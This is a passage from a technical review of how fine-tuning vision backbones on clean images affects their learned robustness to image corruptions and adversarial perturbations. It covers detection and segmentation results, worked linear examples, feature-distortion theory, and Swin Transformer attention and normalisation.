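He and colleagues suggest that augmentation designed for classification teaches a network to ignore where objects are. They then trained the augmented backbones for another 20 epochs on ImageNet with only light augmentation and a low learning rate. The detectors now scored 73.3 with Mixup and 73.1 with AutoAugment, better than with the ordinary backbone. All these scores are for clean images, but the backbones may have lost some robustness during the extra epochs. Michaelis and colleagues saw such a loss on VOC when they trained their restyled backbone further on ordinary images.

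AdvProp's initial advantage was also small enough that it would be hard to tell whether part of it survived fine-tuning. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowers a ResNet-50's mCE by 23.1 points, and DeepAug+ kept an advantage of 4.7 percentage points in relative drop after full fine-tuning on COCO. AdvProp's gain of 6.1 points for B5 is about a quarter as large. If the same proportion survived, D5's relative drop would improve by about 1.2 percentage points, or 0.6 AP on corrupted images, and D2 would gain only about 0.2 AP. These estimates are crude, and might double if Yamada and Otani's corruptions were as mild as they seem. But two detectors that differ by 0.5 to 1 AP on COCO-C could reasonably count as similar, so the result is compatible with the partial survival that Yamada and Otani observed.

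The initial difference in robustness between the backbones is also uncertain. The 6.1-point figure compares two versions of B5 that were both trained with AutoAugment, whereas Chen and colleagues describe their ordinary backbones as pretrained without strong augmentation. If their checkpoints differed from those in that comparison, AdvProp's initial advantage was probably larger than 6.1 points and its disappearance more striking. For Noisy Student, they mention a gain in clean accuracy but give no mCE for B2 or B5, so it is unclear how much more robust those backbones were before fine-tuning.

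### Adversarially trained ResNet-50s

AdvProp keeps clean images in training and uses adversarial ones as a supplement. Standard adversarial training uses adversarial images alone:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the total size of the change, as in ANT, and a larger $\epsilon$ produces a network that withstands stronger attacks. Salman and colleagues published ResNet-50s trained this way on ImageNet and showed that they often transfer to new classification tasks with better clean accuracy than ordinary networks. Yamada and Otani fully fine-tuned four of these ResNet-50s, with $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 5, for detection and segmentation.

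The table lists their relative drops beside those of Regular and DeepAug+. The last column, calculated from the COCO drops, is the clean AP each detector needs to match Regular on corrupted images, as a percentage of Regular's clean AP.

| Backbone | ImageNet-C drop (%) | COCO drop (%) | ADE20K drop (%) | Clean COCO score needed to equal Regular (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 17.3 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 100 |
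| DeepAug+ | 9.1 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 94.0 |
| $\epsilon=0.1$ | 20.7 | 24.4 | 22.3 | 97.2 |
| $\epsilon=1$ | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 93.8 |
| $\epsilon=3$ | 23.2 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 93.0 |
| $\epsilon=5$ | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 92.8 |

On ImageNet-C, a larger $\epsilon$ increased the drop, and all four networks had a larger drop than Regular. The order of the four reversed after fine-tuning, so the network with $\epsilon=0.1$, which had the smallest drop on ImageNet-C, had the largest on both COCO and ADE20K. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness transfer.

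The reversal shows that performance on ImageNet-C is a poor guide to which of these backbones will give the most robust detector. But all four adversarial backbones still had smaller drops than Regular on both new tasks, so it doesn't show that adversarial pretraining is unhelpful. With $\epsilon=5$, the drop was 5.7 points smaller than Regular's on COCO and 3.1 points smaller on ADE20K, a slightly larger advantage than DeepAug+ had on either task. By the measure Yamada and Otani use elsewhere in the paper, adversarial pretraining did at least as well as the best of their augmentation methods, though Swin-T still had a smaller drop on COCO.

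Yamada and Otani's conclusion could still be right about performance on corrupted images. They note that clean performance falls as $\epsilon$ rises, so a smaller relative drop does not necessarily mean a higher corrupted score. If Regular's clean score was the usual 37.3 AP, its corrupted score was about 27.4. To match that, the detector with $\epsilon=5$ would need a clean score of at least 34.6 AP, and the one with $\epsilon=0.1$ at least 36.3. The paper shows absolute scores only in a bar chart without numbers, so small differences between the backbones are hard to judge.

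A higher clean score does not explain the smaller drops, at least among the four adversarial backbones. Between $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\epsilon=5$, both the clean AP and the percentage of it lost to corruption fell, so the detector lost fewer AP points. The detector with $\epsilon=5$ is also better on corrupted images only if its clean AP is at most 4.5% below that of the detector with $\epsilon=0.1$.

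Chen and colleagues reported both clean and corrupted scores for detectors to which they applied an existing adversarial training method during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. For EfficientDet-D1, the relative drop on COCO-C improved from 39.3% to 35.0%, but the corrupted score rose only from 24.4 to 24.7 AP because the clean score fell from 40.2 to 38.0. For the larger D3, the relative drop improved from 38.5% to 34.0%, the corrupted score rose from 28.8 to 29.9, and the clean score fell from 46.8 to 45.3. Since these improvements of more than four points in relative drop came with gains of only 0.3 and 1.1 AP on corrupted images, the adversarially pretrained backbones may also have produced only a small gain on such images, or none.

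The two studies of pretraining also differ in how much detector training could change the backbones. Yamada and Otani probably trained for 12 epochs with the first stage frozen, which would have preserved some early filters learned in adversarial training. Chen and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs. This difference could explain why only one study found an effect of pretraining, although the studies also used different backbones and different kinds of adversarial training.

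### Why attacks and corruptions need separate tests

An adversarial change is the worst small change an attacker can compute for a given image and network. A corruption such as snow doesn't depend on the network, but it changes the image far more. An adversarial change of size $\epsilon=5$, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each value by about 0.013 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Rusak and colleagues trained with noise of size 135, which is 27 times as large. A network that withstands every change up to size 5 may still fail in thick fog, because the foggy image lies far outside the range covered in training.

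A detector can also tolerate corruption yet have no defence against adversarial attacks. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked an ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Its score fell from 80.4 to 0.1. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, the same type of detector kept about 60% of its clean VOC score under the fifteen corruptions.

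Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions overlap. AdvProp trains on adversarial examples and improves mCE, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks were much more robust to fine-grained noise. But the ResNet-50 with $\epsilon=5$, the most resistant of the four to attacks, had the largest drop on ImageNet-C, so corruption robustness still has to be tested on corrupted images.

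### When fine-tuning is adversarial too

Li and colleagues tested whether an adversarially pretrained backbone helps a detector that is also fine-tuned on adversarial images. Earlier work had started such detectors from ordinary backbones. Li and colleagues instead used one of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s in a Faster R-CNN. They measured AP50 on PASCAL VOC, both on clean images and under an attack on the detector's classification loss. AP50 is a score that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

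When all weights were trained with the standard optimiser and learning rate, the detector with an ordinary ImageNet backbone scored 44.6 on clean images and 15.7 under attack, while the detector with the adversarially trained backbone scored 64.7 and 29.0. Li and colleagues also ran adversarial fine-tuning for ten times its usual length without adversarial pretraining, but robustness levelled off well below that of the detector with the adversarially trained backbone. Their full recipe combines this backbone with a different optimiser and a lower backbone learning rate. It raised scores under attack by 7 to 9 points on COCO for three types of detector.

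These results are evidence that pretraining can matter a great deal for robustness to attacks after full fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues did not test corruptions. They also fine-tuned with a loss that penalises vulnerability to attack, unlike a team doing ordinary fine-tuning on clear-weather photographs. The full recipe lowered their Faster R-CNN's AP on clean COCO images to 29.9, from 40.5 with ordinary training. An ordinary Faster R-CNN scores 18.2 AP on COCO-C, so theirs would have to lose less than 39% of its clean AP under corruption to match it.

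The study's most useful evidence on overwriting comes from a series of runs that differ only in the backbone's learning rate. All use AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The rates are multiples of the detector's standard rate, and the last column is calculated from the other two scores.

| Backbone | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack | Share kept under attack (%) |
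|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0 (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 67.5 | 30.8 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 69.0 | 31.1 | 45.1 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 46.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.2 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 48.4 | 18.3 | 37.8 |

Detectors trained at up to a fifth of the standard learning rate kept about 45% of their clean score under attack, as did the detector with a frozen backbone. At the full rate, this share fell to 39.1%, barely above that of the detector with an ordinary backbone. The benefit of adversarial pretraining had almost disappeared, even though the training images were still adversarial. The full rate also lowered the clean score.

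The full learning rate did much less harm with stochastic gradient descent, the older optimiser that Yamada and Otani used for their ResNet-50 detectors. The detector with the adversarially trained backbone kept 44.8% of its clean score under attack, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary backbone. The runs with the two optimisers used the same architecture, pretrained weights and detection data, and all the backbone weights could change in both, so how much robustness survived depended on how the optimiser changed those weights.

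## How fine-tuning on clean images can remove learned robustness

Yamada and Otani attribute the lost robustness of ANT and DeepAug+ to gradient updates that erase features learned during robust pretraining. They infer this from the scores of the finished models. They did not track features or weights during fine-tuning, so their results don't show how the features are erased or whether this fully explains the loss. Even a linear model with two weights can show how training on clean images destroys robustness when nothing in the new task penalises robustness.

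### What the clean loss leaves out

A network's training loss and its gradient are both averages over the training images. Altered images in the training set contribute gradient terms that push the network away from features that corruption disturbs. Fine-tuning on clean images removes those terms, and the remaining terms push the weights towards whatever best predicts the labels of clean images.

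Suppose a model predicts a number $y$, with mean 0 and variance 1, from two features of an image. Feature 1, perhaps a coarse outline, equals $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25. Feature 2, perhaps a fine texture, equals $y$ plus noise of variance only 0.05, but corrupting the image adds 1 to that variance. All the noise is independent. If the model multiplies the features by $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results, its expected squared errors are

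$$E_{\text{clean}}=(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+0.05\,w_2^2,\qquad E_{\text{corrupted}}=E_{\text{clean}}+w_2^2 .$$

Training on corrupted data therefore amounts to training on clean data with a penalty of $w_2^2$ for relying on the fragile feature. The best weights are $(0.672,\,0.160)$, so the model relies mainly on the outline.

Switching to clean training data removes the penalty. At these weights, the gradient is zero for $w_1$ and −0.32 for $w_2$. The penalty had exactly balanced the gradient for $w_2$, so the first step without it raises only $w_2$. As feature 2 contributes more to the prediction, feature 1 becomes redundant and its weight falls. The table shows gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

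| Steps on clean data | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Clean error | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.348 | 0.094 | 0.215 |
| 30 | 0.387 | 0.549 | 0.057 | 0.358 |
| 100 | 0.189 | 0.768 | 0.040 | 0.630 |
| Limit | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.680 |

Error on corrupted data quadruples but stays below 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero. After 30 steps, about 84% of the eventual drop in clean error has occurred, but only 37% of the eventual rise in corrupted error. The remaining steps lower clean error by 0.017 and raise corrupted error by 0.32, so a team that monitored only clean validation scores would have no warning.

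The example exaggerates the conflict between clean and corrupted performance. Its robust weights have more than three times the clean error of the best weights, whereas DeepAug+ was almost as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs. If robustness barely reduces accuracy on clean images, minimizing the clean loss does little to remove it, so a large drop in robustness during fine-tuning would need an additional cause. Fragile features might be more useful for the new task than they were for ImageNet, or the weights might move a long way for reasons unrelated to robustness.

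### Weights that clean images leave alone

Some learned robustness survives fine-tuning on clean images. Suppose the model also has a third feature that equals the disturbance in feature 2 on corrupted images and zero on every clean image. Training on corrupted data then gives the weights $(0.16,\,0.80,\,-0.80)$. The third term cancels the disturbance in feature 2, so the error on corrupted images is 0.040, the same as on clean images.

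The gradient for $w_3$ is proportional to the average of the prediction error times feature 3. On clean images that product is always zero, so $w_3$ stays at −0.80. The other two weights already have their best values for clean data, so fine-tuning on clean images doesn't change them either, and the model keeps all its robustness.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, weakens this protection. With the settings of Yamada and Otani's CIFAR-10 runs and the usual implementation of momentum, a weight that received no gradient would shrink by about 0.005% per step, leaving it at 14% of its original value after the first 50 epochs. Batch normalisation cancels the effect of this shrinkage if all of a filter's weights shrink equally, but not if only some of them lack a gradient.

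A new task can also make the preserved weight harmful. Suppose the new target is $-y$ instead of $y$. Clean training moves the first two weights to −0.16 and −0.80, while the third stays at −0.80. The third weight now doubles the disturbance instead of cancelling it, and the error on corrupted inputs is 2.60. If the third weight were zero, the error would be 0.68. A weight that fine-tuning leaves unchanged can therefore stop cancelling the disturbance, because its effect depends on the other weights.

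### Feature distortion

Kumar et al. (2022) proved a general result about this kind of mismatch in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their model has two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ features, and a head $v$ turns the features into the prediction $v^\top Bx$. Pretraining has supplied a nearly ideal $B$, but the head starts at random or at zero, as it usually does for a new task. The training inputs cover only some directions of the input space. For any direction $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs, gradient updates leave the features $Bu$ unchanged.

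A small example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose the correct output is $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$ and the model's single pretrained feature is exactly this combination. The new training data vary only in $x_1$. If the feature stays frozen, the head learns a weight of 1 and the model is correct on every input.

Full fine-tuning starts with the head $v$ at 0 and changes both layers together. With very small steps, $v^2-b^2$ stays constant, where $b$ is the feature's weight on $x_1$, so $b$ must grow as $v$ grows. Training stops when $v$ reaches 0.668 and $b$ has risen from 0.6 to 0.898, because $0.668\times0.898=0.6$ fits the data perfectly. The feature's weight on $x_2$ is still 0.8, so the model multiplies $x_2$ by $0.668\times0.8=0.535$ instead of 0.8. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The features change in the directions that the training data cover and stay the same elsewhere,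 so no single head is right for both.

Their theorem gives a lower limit for the expected squared error $L_{\text{out}}$ on test inputs that extend beyond the directions of the training data:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{out}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\!\big(\alpha,\;\alpha^2/\|w_\star\|\big)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-e\right),\qquad \alpha^2=\left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right| .$$

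Here $v_0$ is the initial head, $v_\star$ the ideal head and $w_\star$ the ideal model's weights on the raw input. The quantity $\alpha$ is large when the initial head is far from ideal. The factor $c$ measures how far the pretrained features depend on directions missing from the training data, and $e$ bounds the error in those features. The term $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. Adding an irrelevant third input to the small case above makes it meet the theorem's assumptions. With that input and $\sigma_{\min}=1$, the limit is 0.20 and $\sqrt{L_{\text{out}}}$ after fine-tuning is 0.27.

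The limit holds at every moment of training and for arbitrarily small steps, so neither early stopping nor a lower learning rate for the whole network solves the problem in this setting. Early stopping helps in the two-weight example because that model starts with a good predictor, whereas a model with a new head starts with a useless one.

Slowing only the feature layer does help. If $b$ learns at a tenth of the head's rate, the head reaches 0.903 and the model multiplies $x_2$ by 0.722, much closer to the correct 0.8. This may partly explain why Li, Chen and Hu's adversarially pretrained detector did best with the backbone at a tenth of the standard learning rate.

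### What the theorem implies for corruptions

The theorem concerns inputs whose correct output depends on the unfamiliar part of the input. Corruption, however, leaves the correct output unchanged, since a bicycle in snow is still a bicycle. If a corruption changes the input by $u$, the linear model's output changes by $v^\top Bu$, which is near zero for a robust model.

If clean images never vary in the direction $u$ and the pretrained features do not respond to it at all, then $Bu=0$ before and after fine-tuning, so the model stays robust to $u$ whatever the new head does. But if the features respond to $u$ and only the old head cancelled the response, a new head may not cancel it. This second kind of robustness would be lost even with a frozen backbone, since the head is still replaced. ANT and DeepAug+ clearly beat Regular with frozen backbones on COCO and ADE20K, so at least some of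 their robustness was in the features.

Clean images vary in almost every direction that a convolutional network's filters can detect. Each filter in the first layer of a ResNet-50 covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. A single photograph of 224 by 224 pixels supplies over 12,000 such patches, and sensor noise and fine texture make them vary at least slightly in every direction. Filters therefore receive small but nonzero gradients in the directions that resemble noise, so robustness in those directions should erode slowly under plain gradient descent.

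Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW may erode learned robustness faster than stochastic gradient descent does. They divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. This could explain why AdamW at the full learning rate removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial pretraining in Li, Chen and Hu's experiments, while stochastic gradient descent preserved much of it. Li, Chen and Hu did not test this explanation, and the two optimisers' learning rates are not directly comparable.

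### Feature distortion in real networks

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on ten changes of dataset, such as from sketches to photographs or from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. None of the ten involved the common corruptions. On test images similar to the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and training only the head averaged 82.9%. On the changed images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and training only the head averaged 66.2%. Even when they used the changed test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for training only the head.

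Unlike Yamada and Otani, Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. On Living-17, a dataset of 17 animal types, the ResNet-50's features moved by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar kinds. The features of familiar animals moved more, as predicted, and the difference is much larger than the reported uncertainty. But the features of unfamiliar animals still moved 89% as far, so the idea that features stay fixed outside the training data is only loosely true of a deep network. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head before the rest of the network, both distances shrank to about a twentieth, which is good evidence that the untrained head caused most of the movement.

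The advantage of freezing depended on the pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar animals and the frozen backbone scored 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in almost the same way as CIFAR-10.

A detector has an especially large untrained part, since its neck and heads all start from scratch. Feature distortion is therefore a plausible cause of some of the losses on COCO and ADE20K. It cannot be the only cause of lost robustness, because the LAION-2B network in ImageNet-RIB lost most of its accuracy on corrupted images despite starting with a trained head.

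### Distance and curvature

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a simple approximation for how much a network forgets. If fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of $\Delta$, meaning how steeply the loss bends upwards that way. The approximation assumes that pretraining ended near a minimum and that the weights move only a short distance. If the pretraining images included altered copies, part of the rise is lost robustness.

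The formula is exact for the two-weight example. The weights move about 0.82, and the curvature of the corrupted loss in that direction is 1.52. Half the curvature times the squared distance is 0.512, which equals the rise in the corrupted loss from 0.168 to 0.680. Larger steps and longer training can increase the distance, which fits the smaller relative drops that Yamada and Otani saw at lower learning rates. The damage also depends on the direction of the move, because a move in a flat direction raises the corrupted loss only slightly.

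Watts and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 20 to 150 million parameters, pretraining some with SAM, which favours weights where the loss is flat. After fine-tuning on program code to the same performance, a 60-million-parameter model pretrained with SAM had forgotten 80% less than one pretrained ordinarily. ImageNet-RIB provides only weak evidence that the idea holds for image corruptions. The ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-1K with SAM lost slightly less accuracy on ImageNet-C than the one pretrained with AugReg, but their pretraining recipes also differed in other ways.

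In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on clean images and tracked its robustness to attacks. They attacked it every 50 steps early in training, changing each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

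The initial rise is unsurprising, since the new head had to learn the task before it could classify any image, attacked or not. The later fall resembles the two-weight example, where most of the damage comes after most of the gain. But Li and colleagues found no such fall in accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image, such as sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, and this accuracy closely tracked ordinary accuracy. They did not test corrupted images, where accuracy might follow either pattern.

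Their theoretical model contains one robust feature and many fragile ones, as in the examples above, but the classifier gives the robust feature a weight of zero both before and after fine-tuning. The model can therefore describe how a network comes to use many weakly informative features, but not how it loses a robust one.

### Batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation provides a way to lose robustness without changing any weight. When the finished network is in use, each batch-normalisation layer computes

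$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta ,$$

where $z$ is a feature, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the feature's mean and standard deviation. During training, these estimates usually move a tenth of the way towards the current batch's values at every step. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the old estimate remains.

A robust network may have gathered its estimates of $\sigma$ partly from altered images, in which fragile features vary more. Clean images give a smaller $\sigma$, so dividing by it amplifies those features. In the two-weight example, the standard deviation of feature 2 is $\sqrt{2.05}$ on corrupted data and $\sqrt{1.05}$ on clean data. Replacing the corrupted value with the clean one multiplies the feature's influence by 1.40 and raises the corrupted error from 0.168 to 0.176. This increase of 0.008 is small compared with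 the rise of 0.512 from retraining the weights, but a deep network applies such changes at dozens of layers.

The statistics probably did not cause the decline of DeepAug+ in Yamada and Otani's detection runs, because MMDetection freezes them by default. For segmentation on ADE20K, they used the related toolbox MMSegmentation, which normally uses synchronised batch normalisation, pooling statistics across processors, and lets the running estimates adapt. If Yamada and Otani kept those settings, new statistics could explain part of ANT's decline on ADE20K, but only if the statistics stayed fixed in the frozen runs. Otherwise, both sets of runs would have suffered the same effect. A simple test would be to restore the old statistics in the fine-tuned network, or to fine-tune with the statistics fixed.

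### Which layers carry the robustness

Early layers seem to gain little from AugMix. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features at several depths of a ResNet-50 and measured the gap between their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix clearly narrowed the gap at layers 40 and 49, but at layers 1 and 10 it was nearly the same as in a network trained without AugMix.

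The layer numbers appear to count convolutional layers, which would make layer 10 the end of the first stage. MMDetection's default freeze covers only the network up to that point, so it would have protected little of the robustness DeepAug+ gained from AugMix. This fits the similar declines of DeepAug+ on COCO and ADE20K. Yang and colleagues did not examine ANT, whose tolerance of noise may depend more on the early filters.

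They also followed ResNet-18s during ordinary training from random weights. In the early layers, the features of clean and corrupted images were most similar near the start of training, then gradually diverged. High similarity alone is weak evidence of useful robustness, because a layer that discards most of an image can also give similar features for both versions. In a more convincing experiment, they froze the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through training and kept training the deeper layers. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 42.5%, compared with 39.2% when all layers trained to the end. Continuing to train early layers on clean images can therefore reduce corruption robustness, at least when a network learns from scratch.

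In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues measured how much each feature of a pretrained ResNet-18 changed under corruption, relative to the change in the image. The share of stable features fell steadily with depth. They then switched off the less stable half of the first layer's filters and trained a new classifier on clean images. The network lost less accuracy to corruption than when they switched off the more stable half. Deeper layers thus depend on the stability of the early ones, and small changes to early filters could affect robustness throughout the network. Hwang and colleagues found unusually large early-layer changes in fine-tuned LAION networks, which is consistent with this, but they did not show that those changes caused the collapse.

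Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied the reverse process, in which fine-tuning adds robustness. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred ImageNet photographs for at most ten epochs. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, with little or no change on clean or noisy images. In its middle and late layers, the tuned network favoured the correct class more strongly than the original did.

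Gao and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features of clean and blurred images near the end of the network into simpler components, then compared the two sets. Their similarity was almost the same before and after tuning, even though accuracy rose by ten percentage points. Average feature similarity can evidently stay almost constant while the features change in ways that matter for classification. A direct test of Yamada and Otani's explanation would require tracking DeepAug+ through fine-tuning on clean COCO images, and recording the features at each depth and the accuracy of a new classifier trained on them, for both clean and corrupted images. None of these studies did this for a backbone that had learned its corruption robustness from augmentation.

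## What a network's architecture can preserve

Yamada and Otani expected robustness due to architecture to survive fine-tuning because it is not stored in the weights. Their argument has three steps:

1. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but not the operations it performs.
2. Some of those operations make the network less sensitive to corruption, whatever its weights are.
3. The robustness that comes from those operations therefore survives fine-tuning.

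Step 1 is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on step 2. Yamada and Otani do not say which operation in a Swin Transformer has this property.

The argument would also work with a weaker version of step 2, in which an operation reduces sensitivity only for the weights that training on clean images usually finds. Fine-tuning would then produce a fairly robust network even if it overwrote everything learned in pretraining. If this version holds, the same design should also be robust when trained from random weights, so comparisons of networks trained from scratch are relevant evidence.

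### A filter that training cannot change

Step 2 does hold for some operations. In the earlier two-weight example, clean fine-tuning moved the weights to 0.16 for the coarse outline and 0.80 for the fine texture, and corruption added a disturbance of variance 1 to the texture feature. Suppose the model now measures the texture at four neighbouring positions, and a fixed filter averages the four values. On clean images all four values are the same, but corruption disturbs each one independently. Averaging leaves the clean feature as it was and divides the variance of the disturbance by four:

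$$E_{\text{corrupted}}=E_{\text{clean}}+0.25\,w_2^2 .$$

The clean data have not changed, so clean training ends at the same weights. The error on corrupted data is now $0.040+0.25\times0.80^2=0.200$, compared with 0.680 without the filter.

| Model | Corrupted error after training on corrupted data | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.168 | 0.680 |
| Fixed average of four positions | 0.120 | 0.200 |

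Fine-tuning still makes the filtered model less robust, because its weights also move towards the fragile feature. With the filter, however, that move reduces robustness much less.

How much the filter helps depends on the corruption. If the disturbances at any two positions have correlation $\rho$, the average of four has variance $(1+3\rho)/4$. At $\rho=0.5$ the corrupted error after clean fine-tuning is 0.440, and at $\rho=1$ it is 0.680 again. Averaging neighbours should therefore help with sensor noise, which differs from pixel to pixel, but not with fog or a brightness change, which affects neighbouring pixels in nearly the same way.

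Anti-aliased downsampling is a real counterpart of this filter. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping, for example, every second value in each direction. This can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one, and a fixed blur before the shrinking step reduces the effect. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) cites evidence that even a fixed average over two by two positions makes convolutional networks more accurate and more robust. VOneNet instead places a bank of fixed filters, modelled on the primate visual cortex, at the input of an ordinary trainable network.

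A fixed filter gives a guarantee only about information it removes completely. If a blur halves the strength of a fine pattern, a later layer can learn to double it. In the example, averaging entirely removes the differences between the four positions, so no later weights can recover them.

The distinction between weights and architecture is also less clear for such fixed filters, because their values differ from other weights only in that the optimiser doesn't update them. Freezing a learned layer protects it in the same way.

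### When the averaging is learned

Self-attention also averages over positions, but the network computes the averaging weights from the image using learned parameters. Suppose the four positions in the example have positive learned weights that add up to one. As long as all four show the same clean value, the clean loss is the same for any such weights, so its gradient doesn't change them and the model stays as robust as with a fixed filter.

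On a new task, changing the weights can lower the loss. Suppose the label now depends on the texture at only one of the four positions, while the other three show unrelated objects whose values vary just as much. The clean loss is lowest when all the weight is on the relevant position, but corruption at that position then reaches the output undiminished.

| Averaging on the new task | Clean error | Corrupted error |
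|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal weights | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Learned, after clean fine-tuning | 0.040 | 0.680 |

The fixed filter protects robustness here, but it mixes in the unrelated objects, and its clean error is almost five times as high. Learned averaging avoids these problems but loses the protection. Detection and segmentation might well create this kind of conflict, since they require a network to locate objects exactly.

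### Inside a Swin Transformer

The network in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) first cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so a 224 by 224 photograph gives a grid of 56 by 56 patches. Each patch has 48 numbers, three colour values for each of 16 pixels, and in Swin-T a learned linear layer turns them into 96 features.

Attention operates within windows of 7 by 7 patches, so this grid has 64 windows. In the next layer, the windows shift by three patches in each direction, so patches on opposite sides of an old border can share a window and information spreads across the image. Between stages, the network merges each two-by-two group of patches into one, halving the resolution. Swin-T's four stages contain 2, 2, 6 and 2 blocks, each with one attention layer followed by a small network that processes every patch separately.

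In each attention layer, learned matrices turn the features of every patch into a query, a key and a value. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values of all patches in a window, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+B\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query and $B$ is a learned adjustment for the relative position of two patches. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so each output is a weighted average of the values in the window.

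The amount of averaging depends on the attention scores. If a patch gives equal weight to all 49 patches in its window, the variance of independent noise falls to 1/49, or about 2%, of its original value. If one patch's score exceeds all the others by 10, that patch gets 99.8% of the weight and its noise passes through almost unchanged. The scores depend on $Q$, $K$ and $B$, all of which full fine-tuning can change.

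Layer normalisation comes closer to a property that holds for any weights. Before each attention layer, and before the small network that follows it, Swin subtracts the mean of a patch's features and divides by their standard deviation, computing both from the current image. If a corruption multiplies all the features of a patch by the same positive number, the normalisation cancels the change almost exactly. Batch normalisation in a trained ResNet-50 divides by stored values instead, so it does not cancel the change.

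This only partly protects Swin against a loss of contrast, which scales the pixel values towards their mean. The features of a low-contrast patch are a scaled copy of the original features plus a constant contribution from plain grey. The learned first layer determines that contribution, and the normalisation doesn't generally cancel it. Each block also adds its unnormalised input back to its output. In the frozen runs, Swin-T was barely better than Regular on ADE20K's digital corruptions, a group that includes contrast, so any benefit on contrast was small or offset by losses on the other three corruptions in the group.

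Layer normalisation does rule out one way of losing robustness, because it has no running statistics for fine-tuning to replace.

### Does attention filter out noise?

The most developed proposal for why transformers resist corruption is that attention acts as a low-pass filter, which preserves gradual changes across the image and weakens fine patterns, including most noise. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that every matrix of softmax weights is a low-pass filter, regardless of the queries and keys. The paper treats this as a problem because the filtering makes deep transformers lose useful detail.

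A matrix can satisfy the theorem and still remove very little, so the theorem is not enough for step 2. For example, two patches with values 1 and −1 form the finest pattern that two patches can hold. If each patch puts weight $1-a$ on itself and $a$ on the other, attention multiplies the pattern by $1-2a$. The pattern disappears when $a=0.5$, but 98% of it remains when $a=0.01$. Twelve layers with $a=0.01$, as many layers as Swin-T has, would still leave 78%.

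The theorem also covers only the averaging step. The learned value matrix can amplify fine patterns before attention averages them, and the block adds its input back afterwards. Park and Kim also point out that the proof does not guarantee low-pass behaviour for whole attention blocks.

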